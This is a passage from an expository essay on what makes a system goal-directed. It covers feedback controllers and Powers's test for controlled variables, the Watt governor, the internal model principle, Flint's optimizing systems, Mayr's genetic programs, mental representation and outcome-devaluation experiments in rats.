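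Tugby also says that theorists in Nagel's tradition think a system that came about by accident could have a goal, provided it had the right organisation. Suppose an explosion in a scrapyard assembles a working homing torpedo, which rolls into the sea and starts chasing ships. Nobody designed it or benefits from it. On Bedau's account it has no goal, while an identical torpedo from a factory does. Anyone who thinks both torpedoes have a goal has to reject the idea that a goal requires a benefit.

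### Accepting the marble

The remaining option, which Babcock takes, is to accept that the marble has a goal, though only to a very small degree. He relies on McShea's theory in *Upper-directed systems* (2012) that every seemingly goal-directed system is an entity moving within a larger structure. A bacterium swims towards food because the food gives off chemicals that form a gradient around it. If the bacterium drifts off course, it is still in the gradient and can turn back. Babcock treats the marble the same way, with gravity as the larger field.

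He thinks that the bacterium seems more purposeful partly because its behaviour is more mysterious to us. If scientists found a law that predicted the movements of microbes almost perfectly, microbes would look more like falling rocks, but they would be doing the same things as before. This is a good reason not to deny that something has a goal merely because we can explain its behaviour. It doesn't show that the marble has a goal, since we can also explain the Watt governor's behaviour completely, and that explanation involves parts that a bowl does not have.

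Nagel resisted this option because a concept that applies to nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything. Babcock can reply that differences of degree still distinguish processes. He ranks a falling rock below the marble, and the marble below the torpedo, by how far each can stray from its course and still return. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that goal-directedness arises when a thing is partly free to wander and partly directed by the field around it. On this view, the rock has too little freedom, and something the field hardly affected would have too much.

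The ranking needs a measure, and the obvious ones give strange results. Rain that falls almost anywhere in the Mississippi's basin, about 3 million square kilometres, can end up in the Gulf of Mexico, while a homing torpedo may find a ship only from a few kilometres away. If we go by the range of starting points, the rain has more of a goal than the torpedo. Babcock also mentions complexity, which would put the torpedo ahead, but then Bedau's absurd pendulum should also rank highly.

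Bedau points out that if every equilibrium counted as a goal, a faulty system would be directed towards the wrong goal. Suppose a torpedo's rudder jams to the left, so that it goes round in circles. If a wave knocks it sideways, it goes back to circling at the same radius. On this view, circling is now its goal, and it is succeeding. To say that the torpedo is broken, we have to identify its goal by something other than what it now returns to.

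## What a built-in goal adds: reference values, controlled variables and retargeting

A torpedo with a jammed rudder returns to its circle after every push, so something other than the state it returns to must determine its goal. This could be a part inside the torpedo that specifies the goal. Many controllers have such a part. It holds a *reference value*, which the controller compares with what it senses.

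### The parts of a controller

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains these parts using a car's cruise control. The driver reaches 65 miles per hour and presses a button. From then on, four things keep the car near that speed:

- A sensor converts the rotation of the wheels into an electrical signal.
- A stored signal stands for 65 miles per hour. This is the reference value.
- A comparator subtracts the sensed speed from the reference value. At 70 miles per hour, the error is −5.
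- An actuator, here the throttle, gives the engine less fuel when the error is negative and more when it is positive. The fuel provides the power, so the error signal can be weak.

Suppose the throttle sticks and the car slows to 50 miles per hour, where the drag balances the engine. If a gust of wind changes its speed, the car drifts back to 50. But the comparator still shows an error of 15, so we can say that the cruise control is aiming for 65 and failing. The same is true of the torpedo if its steering circuit keeps signaling a turn that the rudder can't make.

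The cruise control senses only the car's speed, not hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug. It changes the fuel supply by whatever amount keeps that speed steady, so a passenger could predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use.

William Powers, a physicist and engineer who turned to psychology, built a theory of behaviour on this point. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. He thought a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* had misled a generation of life scientists. It left out disturbances and labelled the reference value "input", which psychologists mistook for a stimulus from outside. In a tracking experiment, a person asked to hold a marker on a line could decide to hold it slightly above the line instead. The experimenter would see an error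 even though the marker was where the person wanted it.

### A spring and a controller under load

A spring also opposes disturbances, but it has no comparator. If a steady load of 6 newtons pulls on a spring with a stiffness of 2 newtons per centimetre, the spring comes to rest 6/2 = 3 centimetres from its unloaded position and stays there.

Now add a motor that pulls against the load with a force *F*. The distance from the unloaded position is then

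x = (6 − F)/2

Once a second, a controller measures *x* and adds 1 newton to the motor's force for every centimetre of error.

| Second | Motor's force (newtons) | Distance off (centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 0.375 |

The motor's force keeps growing until the error is zero, which happens only when the motor carries the whole 6 newtons. If the load then increases to 8 newtons, the error jumps to 1 centimetre and shrinks again. With the spring alone, the error would have settled at 4 centimetres.

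Many controllers don't bring the error back to zero, so this return can't define control. A simpler, *proportional* controller sets the motor's force according to the present error alone. If it pulls with 4 newtons per centimetre of error, the spring and motor together act like a spring of stiffness 6, which rests 1 centimetre off. The offset can't vanish, because at zero error the motor would exert no force and the load would pull the spring out again. Zero offset doesn't prove that there is a controller either, since a heavy crate on a rough floor doesn't move under a load of 6 newtons.

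The offset does measure how strong a proportional controller is. Let *d* be the error that a disturbance would cause without the controller, and suppose the controller's response removes *G* times whatever error *e* remains. Then e = d − Ge, so

e = d/(1 + G)

*G* is the size of what engineers call the loop gain. For the motor, *d* is 3 and *G* is 2, which gives the 1 centimetre above. Powers estimated a loop gain of at least 30 for practised people in his tracking experiments, which leaves at most about 3% of the disturbance uncorrected.

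### A test for what a system controls

Powers also proposed a test for finding out what a system controls without opening it up.

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Disturb that variable, and work out how much it should move if the system does nothing to oppose the disturbance.
3. Compare this prediction with what happens. If the variable moves much less than predicted, something is opposing the disturbance.
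4. Stop the system from sensing the variable. If the guess was right, the control should end.

In one experiment, Powers showed a practised person four markers that moved up and down side by side on a screen. A computer pushed each marker with its own slow, random disturbance. A single handle moved all four markers by the same amount, two in one direction and two in the other. The person chose one marker and held it as steady as possible.

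The prediction came from treating the handle and the disturbance as unrelated, so that their variances add. If each alone moves the marker with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, each variance is 9, and the marker's standard deviation should be √18, or about 4.2 centimetres. If the handle instead nearly cancels the disturbance, the marker hardly moves.

Powers summarised the comparison in a "stability factor", which is zero if the marker varies as much as predicted and negative if it varies less. It was typically between −4 and −9 for the controlled marker. For the other three, it was between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. When he covered the chosen marker with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, while covering the others had no effect.

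Across Powers's experiments, the handle's position usually correlated above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the person could not see, and below 0.1 with the marker, which the person was watching. A psychologist looking for the cause of the hand's movements by correlation would therefore have rejected the marker. Powers described typical results rather than full data, but the high correlation is easy to check because it follows from good control. If the marker barely moves, the handle must be cancelling the disturbance almost exactly. The low correlation does not follow from good control alone, since a simple proportional controller leaves a small error that is perfectly correlated with the disturbance. But the data suggested that people respond to accumulated error, as the controller in the table does. The marker's error then determines how fast the handle moves rather than its position,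 so the error and the position can be almost uncorrelated.

The test can only identify controlled variables that somebody has thought to test. Powers also asked people to keep some other aspect of the display constant. They could keep two markers level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three in a straight line. An experimenter who tested only the positions of single markers might have concluded that the person was controlling nothing.

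A controlled variable's reference value is the value it has when nothing disturbs it. Powers applied this to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its food supply at 2 pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, the rat should press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20, it should press 40 times. If the experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute while each earned pellet takes 10 presses, the rat should press only 10 times a minute, and with 2 free pellets a minute it should stop. Powers said these predictions agreed with what experimenters had seen.

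### Blocking a signal and removing a force

The spring would pass the first three steps if the prediction left the spring out, since the load would then be predicted to move much further than it does. The fourth step excludes the spring because its stretch produces its pull, so nobody can stop it from registering the stretch without also removing the pull. Covering a marker with cardboard, by contrast, leaves the person's arm as strong as before.

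The same step excludes the marble in the bowl, the compass needle and the torpedo on a rope. The only way to stop the rope from "informing" the torpedo where the ship is would be to cut it, and then nothing would move the torpedo. But a homing torpedo with its sensor covered still has a motor and a rudder.

This gives a practical meaning to the difference between a signal and a pull, which Rosenblueth and colleagues needed but did not define. Defining a signal by the information it conveys doesn't work as well. In *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) describe a signal as any variation in a physical or chemical medium that can convey information or serve as a sign. The stretch of a spring also conveys information, as when a kitchen scale shows a weight, but the spring would pull just as hard if nobody read the dial.

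### Does the Watt governor contain a reference value?

The Watt governor passes the fourth step, since when its belt is removed, the engine still has steam but its speed is no longer regulated. It is much less clear that the governor has a reference value, because it has no separate comparator or stored number.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in 1995 as an example of a system that works without representations. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) contrasts the governor with a computer doing the same job, which would start by measuring the flywheel's speed. The paper suggests that, because the governor's parts all act on one another by force, people hesitate to say its arms represent the speed.

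Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give equations for the speed at which a simple governed engine settles:

cos ψ = L/k

n²ω² = g/(l·cos ψ)

Here ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, *L* is the load on the engine, *k* is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque, *n* is the gear ratio, ω is the engine's speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the length of the arms. Together, the equations give

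ω² = gk/(n²lL)

If the load increases by 21%, the engine slows by about 9% and stays at the lower speed, so it doesn't always return to the same speed. In this respect, the governor is like the proportional controller and the spring.

One can still describe the governor as if it had a target. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg do this with active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways to reduce prediction errors. In their description, the governor "observes" the angle of its arms, "expects" the angle they would settle at under the present load, and changes the steam supply to reduce the difference. When several constants are chosen suitably, this description gives the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

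They don't conclude that the governor makes predictions. The uncertainties in the model belong to the person describing the governor, so it would be a category mistake to look for them in its metal parts. They also note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The expected angle is the one at which the engine's torque balances the load, so it changes whenever the load does, and nothing in the governor stores it.

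The settled speed still depends on the machine's design. For a given load, doubling the gear ratio halves the speed, and longer arms lower it. The governor has no separate part that acts as a reference value, so it has one only if the term covers whatever fixes the settled speed. By that definition, the length of an unloaded spring is a reference value too. Asking whether the signal can be blocked distinguishes the governor from the spring much better than asking whether there is a reference value.

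### Does good control require an inner model?

Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Control theorists have a more precise version, the *internal model principle*. Roughly, a controller that can fully cancel a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them.

The spring and motor show why someone might believe this. When the load is a steady 6 newtons, the motor's stored force settles at 6 newtons and stays there with no error. Now suppose the load increases by 1 newton every second. The controller in the table ends up with a constant error of 1 centimetre, because its force grows only when there is an error. To remove the error, the controller has to increase its force by 1 newton a second even when it senses no error, which means it must contain something that grows as the load does.

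Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a general version of the result:

- The environment runs by itself and disturbs the thing under control, which engineers call the plant. The controller senses and acts on the plant.
- The controller succeeds. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters the target states and remains there.
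- Once the system has settled, the controller's next state depends only on its present state and no longer on the plant.
- Each state that the environment can be in after the system settles goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

They consider the last assumption hard to motivate. The third is also strong. A thermostat that keeps a draughty room within a degree of 20°C must keep responding to the draughts, so it violates the third assumption even though it controls the temperature well.

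A "model" in this theory is a way of matching states. Suppose the environment cycles through morning, afternoon, evening and night, while the controller alternates between states A and B. We can match morning and evening with A, and afternoon and night with B. Whenever the environment moves one step, the controller moves to the matching state, so the controller models the environment. The matching would fail if morning and afternoon were both matched with A, because the controller would move to B when morning turned to afternoon.

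Under the first three assumptions, the settled controller models the whole system, including itself. The fourth assumption is needed to show that the controller models the environment in particular. The definition is also very permissive. A controller that settles into one unchanging state satisfies it trivially, since we can match every state of the environment with that state.

Baltieri and colleagues stress that such a model is a map between two systems, which exists in an engineer's description of them and need not be a mechanism inside the controller. They also prove that one can interpret the map as beliefs that change over time, with each state of the controller standing for the states of the world that match it. These beliefs are unusual because observations don't affect them.

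*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) describes a mathematical condition checkable using only information available within the robot. If the condition holds, the robot's internal states come to mirror the structure of its environment. Such mirroring is a stronger kind of model, but it requires more than successful control.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. For an outside observer, a Watt governor can *be* a model of its environment. To say that a system *has* a model is a hypothesis about how it works, which the paper holds can be justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. By this standard, the internal model principle shows at most that successful controllers are models.

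### Flint's optimizing systems

All of this assumes that we can tell the controller apart from the thing it controls. Alex Flint, a researcher in agent foundations, defines an *optimizing system* without this assumption. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it along the way. The system includes everything that takes part in the process.

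One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². The program starts with an estimate and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of this function. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

new x = x − 0.05·4x(x² − 2)

From an estimate of 1, the program moves to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 mid-run, the next estimate is 1.2 and the program carries on from there. Most programs can't recover like this and usually crash or give a wrong answer when an important variable is overwritten.

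Like the marble in its bowl, the program has a limited basin, although Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number. With the same step size, an estimate of 3 leads to −1.2 and then to the negative root, −1.414, while an estimate of 5 leads to numbers that grow without limit.

His other main example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with a blueprint, food, power and building materials. The target configurations are those in which the materials form the house in the blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls during the night, the builders put them back the next day. This system can't recover from everything either, since scrambling all the atoms in the chamber would destroy the builders.

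Flint contrasts his definition with one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measures optimization by how unlikely it is that an outcome at least as good, by the agent's preferences, would have come about by itself. If only 1 in 1,024 equally likely arrangements of the building materials is at least as good as the finished house, the builders have achieved 10 bits of optimization. (The real figure would be far higher.) Yudkowsky's measure requires knowing the final state and what the agent wanted. Flint's definition depends instead on what would happen after a disturbance.

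### Bottle caps and livers

The AI researcher Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to show how definitions of optimization can go wrong. The cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which is a very small part of the space they could otherwise occupy, so a definition based on improbable results might count the cap as an optimizer.

Flint's definition excludes it because the target is no smaller than the basin. Both consist of the arrangements with all the water in the bottle, and if someone moves a molecule outside, nothing brings it back. But requiring a smaller target also excludes some systems that do seem to have goals. For example, a machine might guard a chess position against anyone who tries to disturb it, but permanently stop defending it as soon as a piece moves. Its target and basin are also the same, although it may work very hard to keep the pieces in place.

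As a second example, Filan asks whether a person's liver is an optimizer of that person's income, since someone without a working liver could not earn money. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that it makes no sense to ask which part does the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

This avoids calling the liver an income optimizer, but it gives up too much. If a torpedo chases a ship, we want to be able to say that the torpedo has the goal, not the ship or the sea. We can also say that the liver helps regulate the body's chemistry, and test this by disturbing that chemistry. Lowering the person's salary would presumably produce no response from the liver.

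### Three measures and three systems

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation the system can withstand, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it changes. *Retargetability* is how small a change to the system can make it pursue a different end equally well. Flint asks whether a microscopic change is enough.

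| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | recovers from pushes, but not from a barrier | no separate optimizer | no microscopic change gives it a new target |
| Growing tree | recovers from lost leaves and branches, and can sprout again from a stump | no separate optimizer | needs changes to the DNA in all its cells |
| Robot that moves a ball | can lift the ball over a barrier, but a cut wire may stop it | robot and ball are separate | a few changes to its memory are enough |

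The robot can get the ball around an obstacle, so it passes the kind of test that James set for Romeo. Flint therefore ranks a ball with a robot above a ball alone for robustness. But this ranking depends on which perturbations we include, because the robot also adds new ways to fail. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

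### Is it just a new name for an attractor?

Flint acknowledges that his optimizing systems are very close to dynamical systems with attractors. Critics add that the part of his definition about perturbations is redundant, because a basin is by definition the set of states from which the system reaches the target, so a push that leaves the system inside the basin can't stop it from getting there. They are right, especially because Flint includes everything in the system, so even a new barrier in the valley is a change in the system's state. His account mainly adds the three measures, which distinguish some attractors from others.

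Another objection is that the size of the basin depends on how we describe the system. A program that sets a 1-bit variable to 0 at every step reduces two possible states to one. If the variable has 64 bits, the same instruction reduces about 18 billion billion states to one, although the task is no harder. We can also enlarge the basin as much as we like, without enlarging the target, by adding irrelevant variables that always reset to zero. A critic who raised this problem suggested using the simplest description of the system, but observers may disagree about which is simplest.

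A metal bar that is hot at one end raises a similar problem. Heat flows along the bar until its temperature is uniform, whatever the starting pattern. If a state is a pattern of temperatures, the target is tiny and the bar is an optimizing system. Flint considers a related case, the universe as a whole, and replies that almost all its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so the target is nearly as large as the basin. The same reply works for the bar if a state is an exact arrangement of atoms, since nearly all arrangements with the same energy have an almost uniform temperature. So whether the bar counts as an optimizing system depends on how its states are described.

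Exact descriptions also create a problem for the examples that Flint wants to keep. The marble's position becomes more predictable as it settles, but friction warms the bowl, and the entropy of the marble and bowl together does not fall. Flint suggests we could assume an outside source of power or consider only a limited period, but in either case we would still have to choose which features of the system count as its state.

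The definition also leaves out some methods of optimization. For example, a program could find the minimum of a function in one pass by solving an equation. If someone changes an intermediate result, this program gives the wrong answer because, like the snake's strike, it has no feedback.

### A boundary or a scale?

Retargetability looks like the most promising of Flint's measures for telling the torpedo from the marble. A cruise control can hold 55 miles per hour as easily as 65, and flipping the sign of a calculation might make the robot take the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest. Flint suggests that such changes may point towards something like the concept of an agent.

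But a change that is small by everyday standards can also retarget the marble. If a shallow bowl is 40 centimetres wide and curved like a sphere with a radius of 1 metre, raising one edge by 7 millimetres tilts it by about 1° and moves its lowest point by about 17 millimetres. The marble then returns to the new resting place almost as reliably as it did to the old one. Only a rule that the change must be microscopic would exclude the marble, and that rule would also exclude turning the dial on an old thermostat.

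The tree's place on the scale also changes during its life. Flint ranks it between the ball and the robot because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. When the tree was a single fertilised cell, editing that one cell would have been enough. But the tree doesn't seem to have become less directed towards growing as its cells multiplied.

A small change can also redirect a system that has no goal. A marble run might have a gate that sends each marble into one of two equally deep bowls. Moving the gate by a centimetre changes where every later marble ends up, and a marble still returns to the bottom of its new bowl if someone nudges it. The run is easy to retarget, but it only guides marbles downhill. Conversely, a homing torpedo with its target setting soldered in place would chase ships just as well as one with an adjustable setting.

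Retargetability is therefore a scale, and a system's position on it doesn't settle whether the system has a goal. It is more informative if we also ask where the change has to be made. A thermostat set to 20°C will heat the room to 23°C if its sensor reads 3 degrees too low. If its heater loses half its power instead, a thermostat that accumulates error will run the heater harder and still reach 20°C, provided the heater remains strong enough. A small change to what the thermostat senses or compares gives it a new target, while it compensates for a much larger change to the heater. The marble run has no such division, and if a twig blocks its channel, the marbles stop there.

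## Programs and representations of the goal

Israel Scheffler asked why a rat's goal should be eating and not the defecating that always follows. He raised two other difficulties for accounts like Braithwaite's. A system can pursue something that does not exist, and the same behaviour can fit several different goals. Both suggest that a system's goal depends at least partly on something inside it, just as a thermostat's goal depends on its setting.

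### Seeking what is not there

Okasha gives the example of a salmon that swims back towards the stream where it hatched, although the stream has since dried up. An observer who identifies goals from successes cannot identify this salmon's goal, because it will never succeed. As Tugby reports, the philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts with this weakness "trial and success" theories.

Signals from the goal can't explain what the salmon is doing either, because a dry stream bed has no water to carry a scent or a current to the fish. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that purposeful behaviour needs such signals at some time, and the stream did send them when the salmon was young. But those signals stopped long ago, so whatever guides the fish now must be something they left behind in it. Scheffler's cat doesn't have even past signals from its goal, because it crouches at a mousehole with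 no mouse behind it. The cat may have learned from other mice, but no signal has ever come from the mouse it is waiting for.

Tugby considers a repair based on what would have happened. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, and if the stream were still flowing, the salmon would have swum up it. This allows for failure. But the cat would probably have chased a bird too, so the repair runs into Scheffler's other difficulty, which is what entitles us to say that the cat is waiting for a mouse and not, say, a bird.

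More experiments might not settle the matter. Suppose somebody sends a clockwork mouse out of the hole and the cat pounces on it. The cat has succeeded if it is after anything small that scurries, but failed if it is after mice and mistook the toy for one. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what the cat took the toy for, which is a fact about its internal state.

Okasha similarly thinks that a system's behaviour is compatible with many different goals. Considering how it would behave in hypothetical situations may help, but he thinks it is better to appeal directly to internal factors. He also points out that people are often neither plastic nor persistent. They take up a goal briefly and then do something else, or give up when their first attempt fails. Theorists still count human action as goal-directed, and he suspects their real reason is that it comes from a mental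 representation of the goal.

### Mayr's programs

Ernst Mayr looked to a program for the internal factor. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he complained that philosophers used *telos* for both a goal and a mere endpoint. In the second sense, he wrote, the *telos* of a rainstorm is the moment it stops raining, and the *telos* of night is day.

Mayr used the term *teleomatic* for processes that have only an endpoint, like the spread of gas molecules through a box. They happen automatically and stop when they run out of potential, as when hot iron cools, or when something gets in the way, as when a falling object hits the ground. Mayr thought it made no sense to ask what such a process is for. A *teleonomic* process owes its goal-directedness to a program, which he defined as "coded or prearranged information that controls a process" and leads it towards a goal. The program contains a blueprint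 of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint.

Locating the goal in a program answers the worry about backward causation. A program is a material thing that exists before the process starts, so the goal that guides the process is already present, not in the future. This also explains how a salmon can head for a stream that has dried up, since the program in the salmon is the same whether or not the stream still has water.

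Mayr distinguished several kinds of program:

- A *closed* program has all its instructions in the DNA. He thought that most instinctive behaviour in insects was of this kind.
- An *open* program leaves room for information that the animal acquires during its life. A young gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent, but experience supplies the particular object that it follows.
- A *somatic* program is in the body and not in the genes. When a turkey displays to a hen, the instructions come from his nervous system, which developed under the control of his DNA but now works independently of it.

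A salmon presumably needs an open program, because salmon of the same species return to different streams.

Mayr accepted that negative feedback is common in teleonomic processes, particularly in development, where disturbances constantly threaten to push the embryo off course. But he denied that feedback is their essence. He thought that feedback helps a process reach its goal more precisely, and that the characteristic feature of these processes is a mechanism that starts them. This is plausible for a swallow's migration, since correcting errors of direction can keep the swallow on course but can't explain why it sets off for the south. It is less plausible for a thermostat, in which a single comparison of temperatures both starts and stops the heater.

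Mayr's category of the teleonomic covers only activities. Nahas explains that, for Mayr, a torpedo can behave teleonomically when it runs but is not purposive in storage. So the program must be operating, not just present.

The definition of a program is less strict than it looks because it covers "prearranged" information as well as coded information. In 1974 Mayr was willing to include loaded dice, which somebody has fixed to land a certain way. A loaded die contains a weight but no instructions, and gravity largely determines how it lands, much as it determines where the marble stops. By 1992 he had decided that artifacts were only analogous to teleonomic systems. This excludes the die, but it is hard to reconcile with his claims that the biologist's "program" is strictly equivalent to the information theorist's and that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. By those standards,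 a torpedo with an onboard computer should count as teleonomic.

The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that if a program is whatever makes an outcome predictable, then a stone is programmed to fall to the ground. Nagel had made the same argument about radioactive decay. Mayr answered that prediction does not define a program, and that by Engels's reasoning a stone that falls in the mountains and kills somebody was programmed to kill that person. This seems unfair to her, because nobody could have predicted the death from knowing that the stone was loose. Mayr had a better reply about uranium. He said that every piece decays according to the same law, whereas programs are specific and often unique. Two salmon at a fork in a river may turn different ways because of something each carries inside it, but two samples of the same isotope never differ in their rate of decay.

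### Nagel's objections

Nagel argued that programs can control processes that have no goal. When a doctor taps a patient just below the kneecap, inherited wiring in the nervous system makes the leg kick. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel thought the kick isn't goal-directed, because it lacks persistence. If the doctor holds the leg down, the reflex doesn't raise the foot some other way.

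Mayr accepted that some reflexes are teleonomic, such as the eyelid closing when an object comes near the eye. He dismissed the knee jerk as an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sounds a heart makes. But the blink and the knee jerk both come from inherited wiring, so he was distinguishing them by their usefulness, not by whether a program controls them. The knee jerk may also have been a poor example for both men. The tap that triggers it briefly stretches a thigh muscle, and the same reflex probably helps stop a standing person's knee from buckling.

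Nagel's other counterexample was the clock. Mayr wanted to include clocks but exclude automatic processes. Nagel argued that, to be consistent, Mayr would have to exclude clocks too, because a clock runs automatically once somebody has wound it. Mayr's 1992 version avoids this objection by no longer including artifacts.

Okasha doesn't rule on either counterexample, which fits his doubt that Nagel and Mayr could take their own sorting of cases for granted.

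Okasha rejects what he regards as Nagel's main objection. Nagel pointed out that nobody can observe the program that controls an organism's behaviour, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Mayr admitted that biologists infer a program's existence from what the organism does. But Okasha replies that how we tell whether something has a goal is a different question from what having a goal consists in. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about atoms, but the number of protons in its atoms is what makes it gold. Similarly, we might recognise goals by watching behaviour even if having a goal consists in containing a program.

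This reply shows only that the program view could be true. If biologists inferred a program whenever behaviour looked goal-directed, with no other evidence for it, the program would explain very little. They would need to find the program, or at least use it to predict something that the behaviour had not already shown.

Okasha doubts that the genome contains the kind of program Mayr describes. Genes play a crucial part in all of Mayr's examples, but which genes are active often depends on conditions outside the cell. In many turtles, for instance, egg temperature determines whether embryos become male or female. Okasha describes the genome as highly reactive rather than a fixed store of instructions, and he thinks that calling the program "open" does little to help. An open program is still supposed to start the process, and in the turtle it is hard to say why the genes, rather than the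 warmth of the sand, should count as starting it.

### States that resemble wanting

Andrew Woodfield suggested a different internal factor in 1976. He thought that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and that a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. A person who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water has a goal in the core sense, and a torpedo might have one in the broader sense.

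The analogy between the torpedo's target setting and a desire is reasonable. A desire for water lasts until the person drinks, and it works together with information about where the water is. The target setting likewise lasts until the torpedo hits something or runs down, and it works together with what the sensor detects.

Nagel's counterexample was a tadpole developing into a frog. He thought this process was clearly goal-directed, but could see no useful sense in which a complex of genetic material in the tadpole resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees that an embryo taking shape is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. But he points out that Woodfield could still be right that biologists who attribute goals to such processes are partly treating them as if they were people. Woodfield's account would then correctly describe how we use the word "goal", but the tadpole would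 have a goal only in the sense that we talk as if it did.

In his own proposal, Okasha keeps the inner state but drops the comparison with wanting. He suggests that goal-directed processes may all occur in systems with an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the process. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to parts of the brain whose workings nobody is aware of. He thinks this view improves on Mayr's because biology needs the notion of representation anyway, and because it explains why deliberate human action belongs in the same class as other goal-directed processes.

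Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, recounts that Edward Manier in 1971 and Frederick Adams in 1979 had already answered Scheffler by arguing that a feedback system is directed at a goal because an internal representation of that goal governs it, whether or not the system ever gets there. Garson also suggests that Mayr's programs were representations under another name, since saying that one thing carries information about another is close to saying that the first represents the second.

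### What makes a state a representation

The shape of a bowl helps cause a marble to settle at the bottom, but it doesn't seem to represent the bottom. So an inner state doesn't represent an outcome just because it causes the system to reach that outcome.

A common requirement is that a representation can be wrong. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, calls the possibility of error one of the most challenging things for a theory of representation to explain. The requirement must be adjusted for representations of goals. If a ship's log records that the ship is in Lisbon when it is in Cádiz, the log is false. But if the captain has orders to sail to Lisbon and the ship is still in Cádiz, the orders are merely unfulfilled. Like the orders, a state that represents a goal must be able to persist while the goal is unmet, and some other part of the system must use it to determine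 what the system does next.

A thermostat's setting passes this test. It stays at 20°C even when the room is at 15°C or the heater is broken, and the comparator uses it to determine whether to call for heat. The bowl fails because its shape only pushes on the marble, and no other part of the system uses that shape as a guide.

It is harder to say exactly what the setting represents. In the earlier example, the thermostat's sensor reads 3 degrees too low, so the heater keeps the room at 23°C when the dial is at 20. If the setting represents whatever temperature makes the error signal zero, it represents 23°C and the thermostat is working perfectly. To say that it represents 20°C and that the thermostat is keeping the room at the wrong temperature, we have to consider what the parts are supposed to do.

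According to Garson, many philosophers explain a misrepresentation as something like a sign that fails to perform its function. A temperature sensor's function, for example, is to register the true temperature, so a reading that is too low is an error. Garson adds that defining representation by function looks more promising than the reverse, because functions are much more widespread. A heart has a function but doesn't represent anything.

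This could make a theory of goals circular. If a goal requires a representation, a representation requires a function, and Tugby is right that functions depend on goals, then the theory explains goals in terms of goals. Anyone who follows Manier and Adams must therefore either explain representation without functions or explain functions without goals, for example by the history of natural selection. Without such an explanation, an engineer can identify the part of the thermostat that holds its goal, but must look outside the thermostat to determine that the goal is 20°C and not 23°C.

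The case that a genome represents a goal is weaker than the case that a thermostat does. Garson lists several philosophers and biologists, including John Maynard Smith, who have defended the idea that genes carry information in a scientifically respectable sense. This is easiest to accept for proteins, because the order of bases in a gene specifies the order of amino acids in a protein. But nothing in a tadpole is known to store the shape of a frog and compare the tadpole with it. Such a stored shape also seems unnecessary to explain Driesch's sea urchin experiments, since cells that respond to their position could produce the same results.

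Okasha accepts that it is more controversial to say that genes represent the adult than to say that a brain represents the world. If the genome doesn't represent the adult, his proposal implies that a tadpole's development is not goal-directed in the same sense as a person's trip to the kitchen. Nagel would have counted this against the proposal. Okasha is instead willing to conclude that the processes people call goal-directed may have no single thing in common.

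### Changing what the reward is worth

Experiments can test whether an animal's behaviour depends on a representation of a goal. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. It may press because it expects pellets and wants them. Or the sight of the lever may trigger a press out of habit, because food has followed pressing in the past. As long as the rat likes the pellets, an observer will see the same behaviour in both cases.

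In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to tell these cases apart, which researchers now call *outcome devaluation*. It has three stages:

1. Train a rat to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Make the food less attractive while the rat is away from the lever.
3. Put the rat back with the lever, and count its presses while no food arrives.

*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* describes a typical version of the procedure. After training, the rats had free access to sugar solution for 30 minutes a day on three days. Each day, the researchers then injected half of them with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick, and the other half with harmless salt water. Over the next two days, they returned all the rats to the lever for two ten-minute tests without sugar.

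The test has to be run without food, because otherwise even a rat that pressed only out of habit could learn from each disgusting mouthful to press less. The rat has never pressed the lever and felt sick as a result, so without food it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is now unpleasant. If the rat presses less from the start, something inside it must connect the lever to the sugar and the sugar to its new value.

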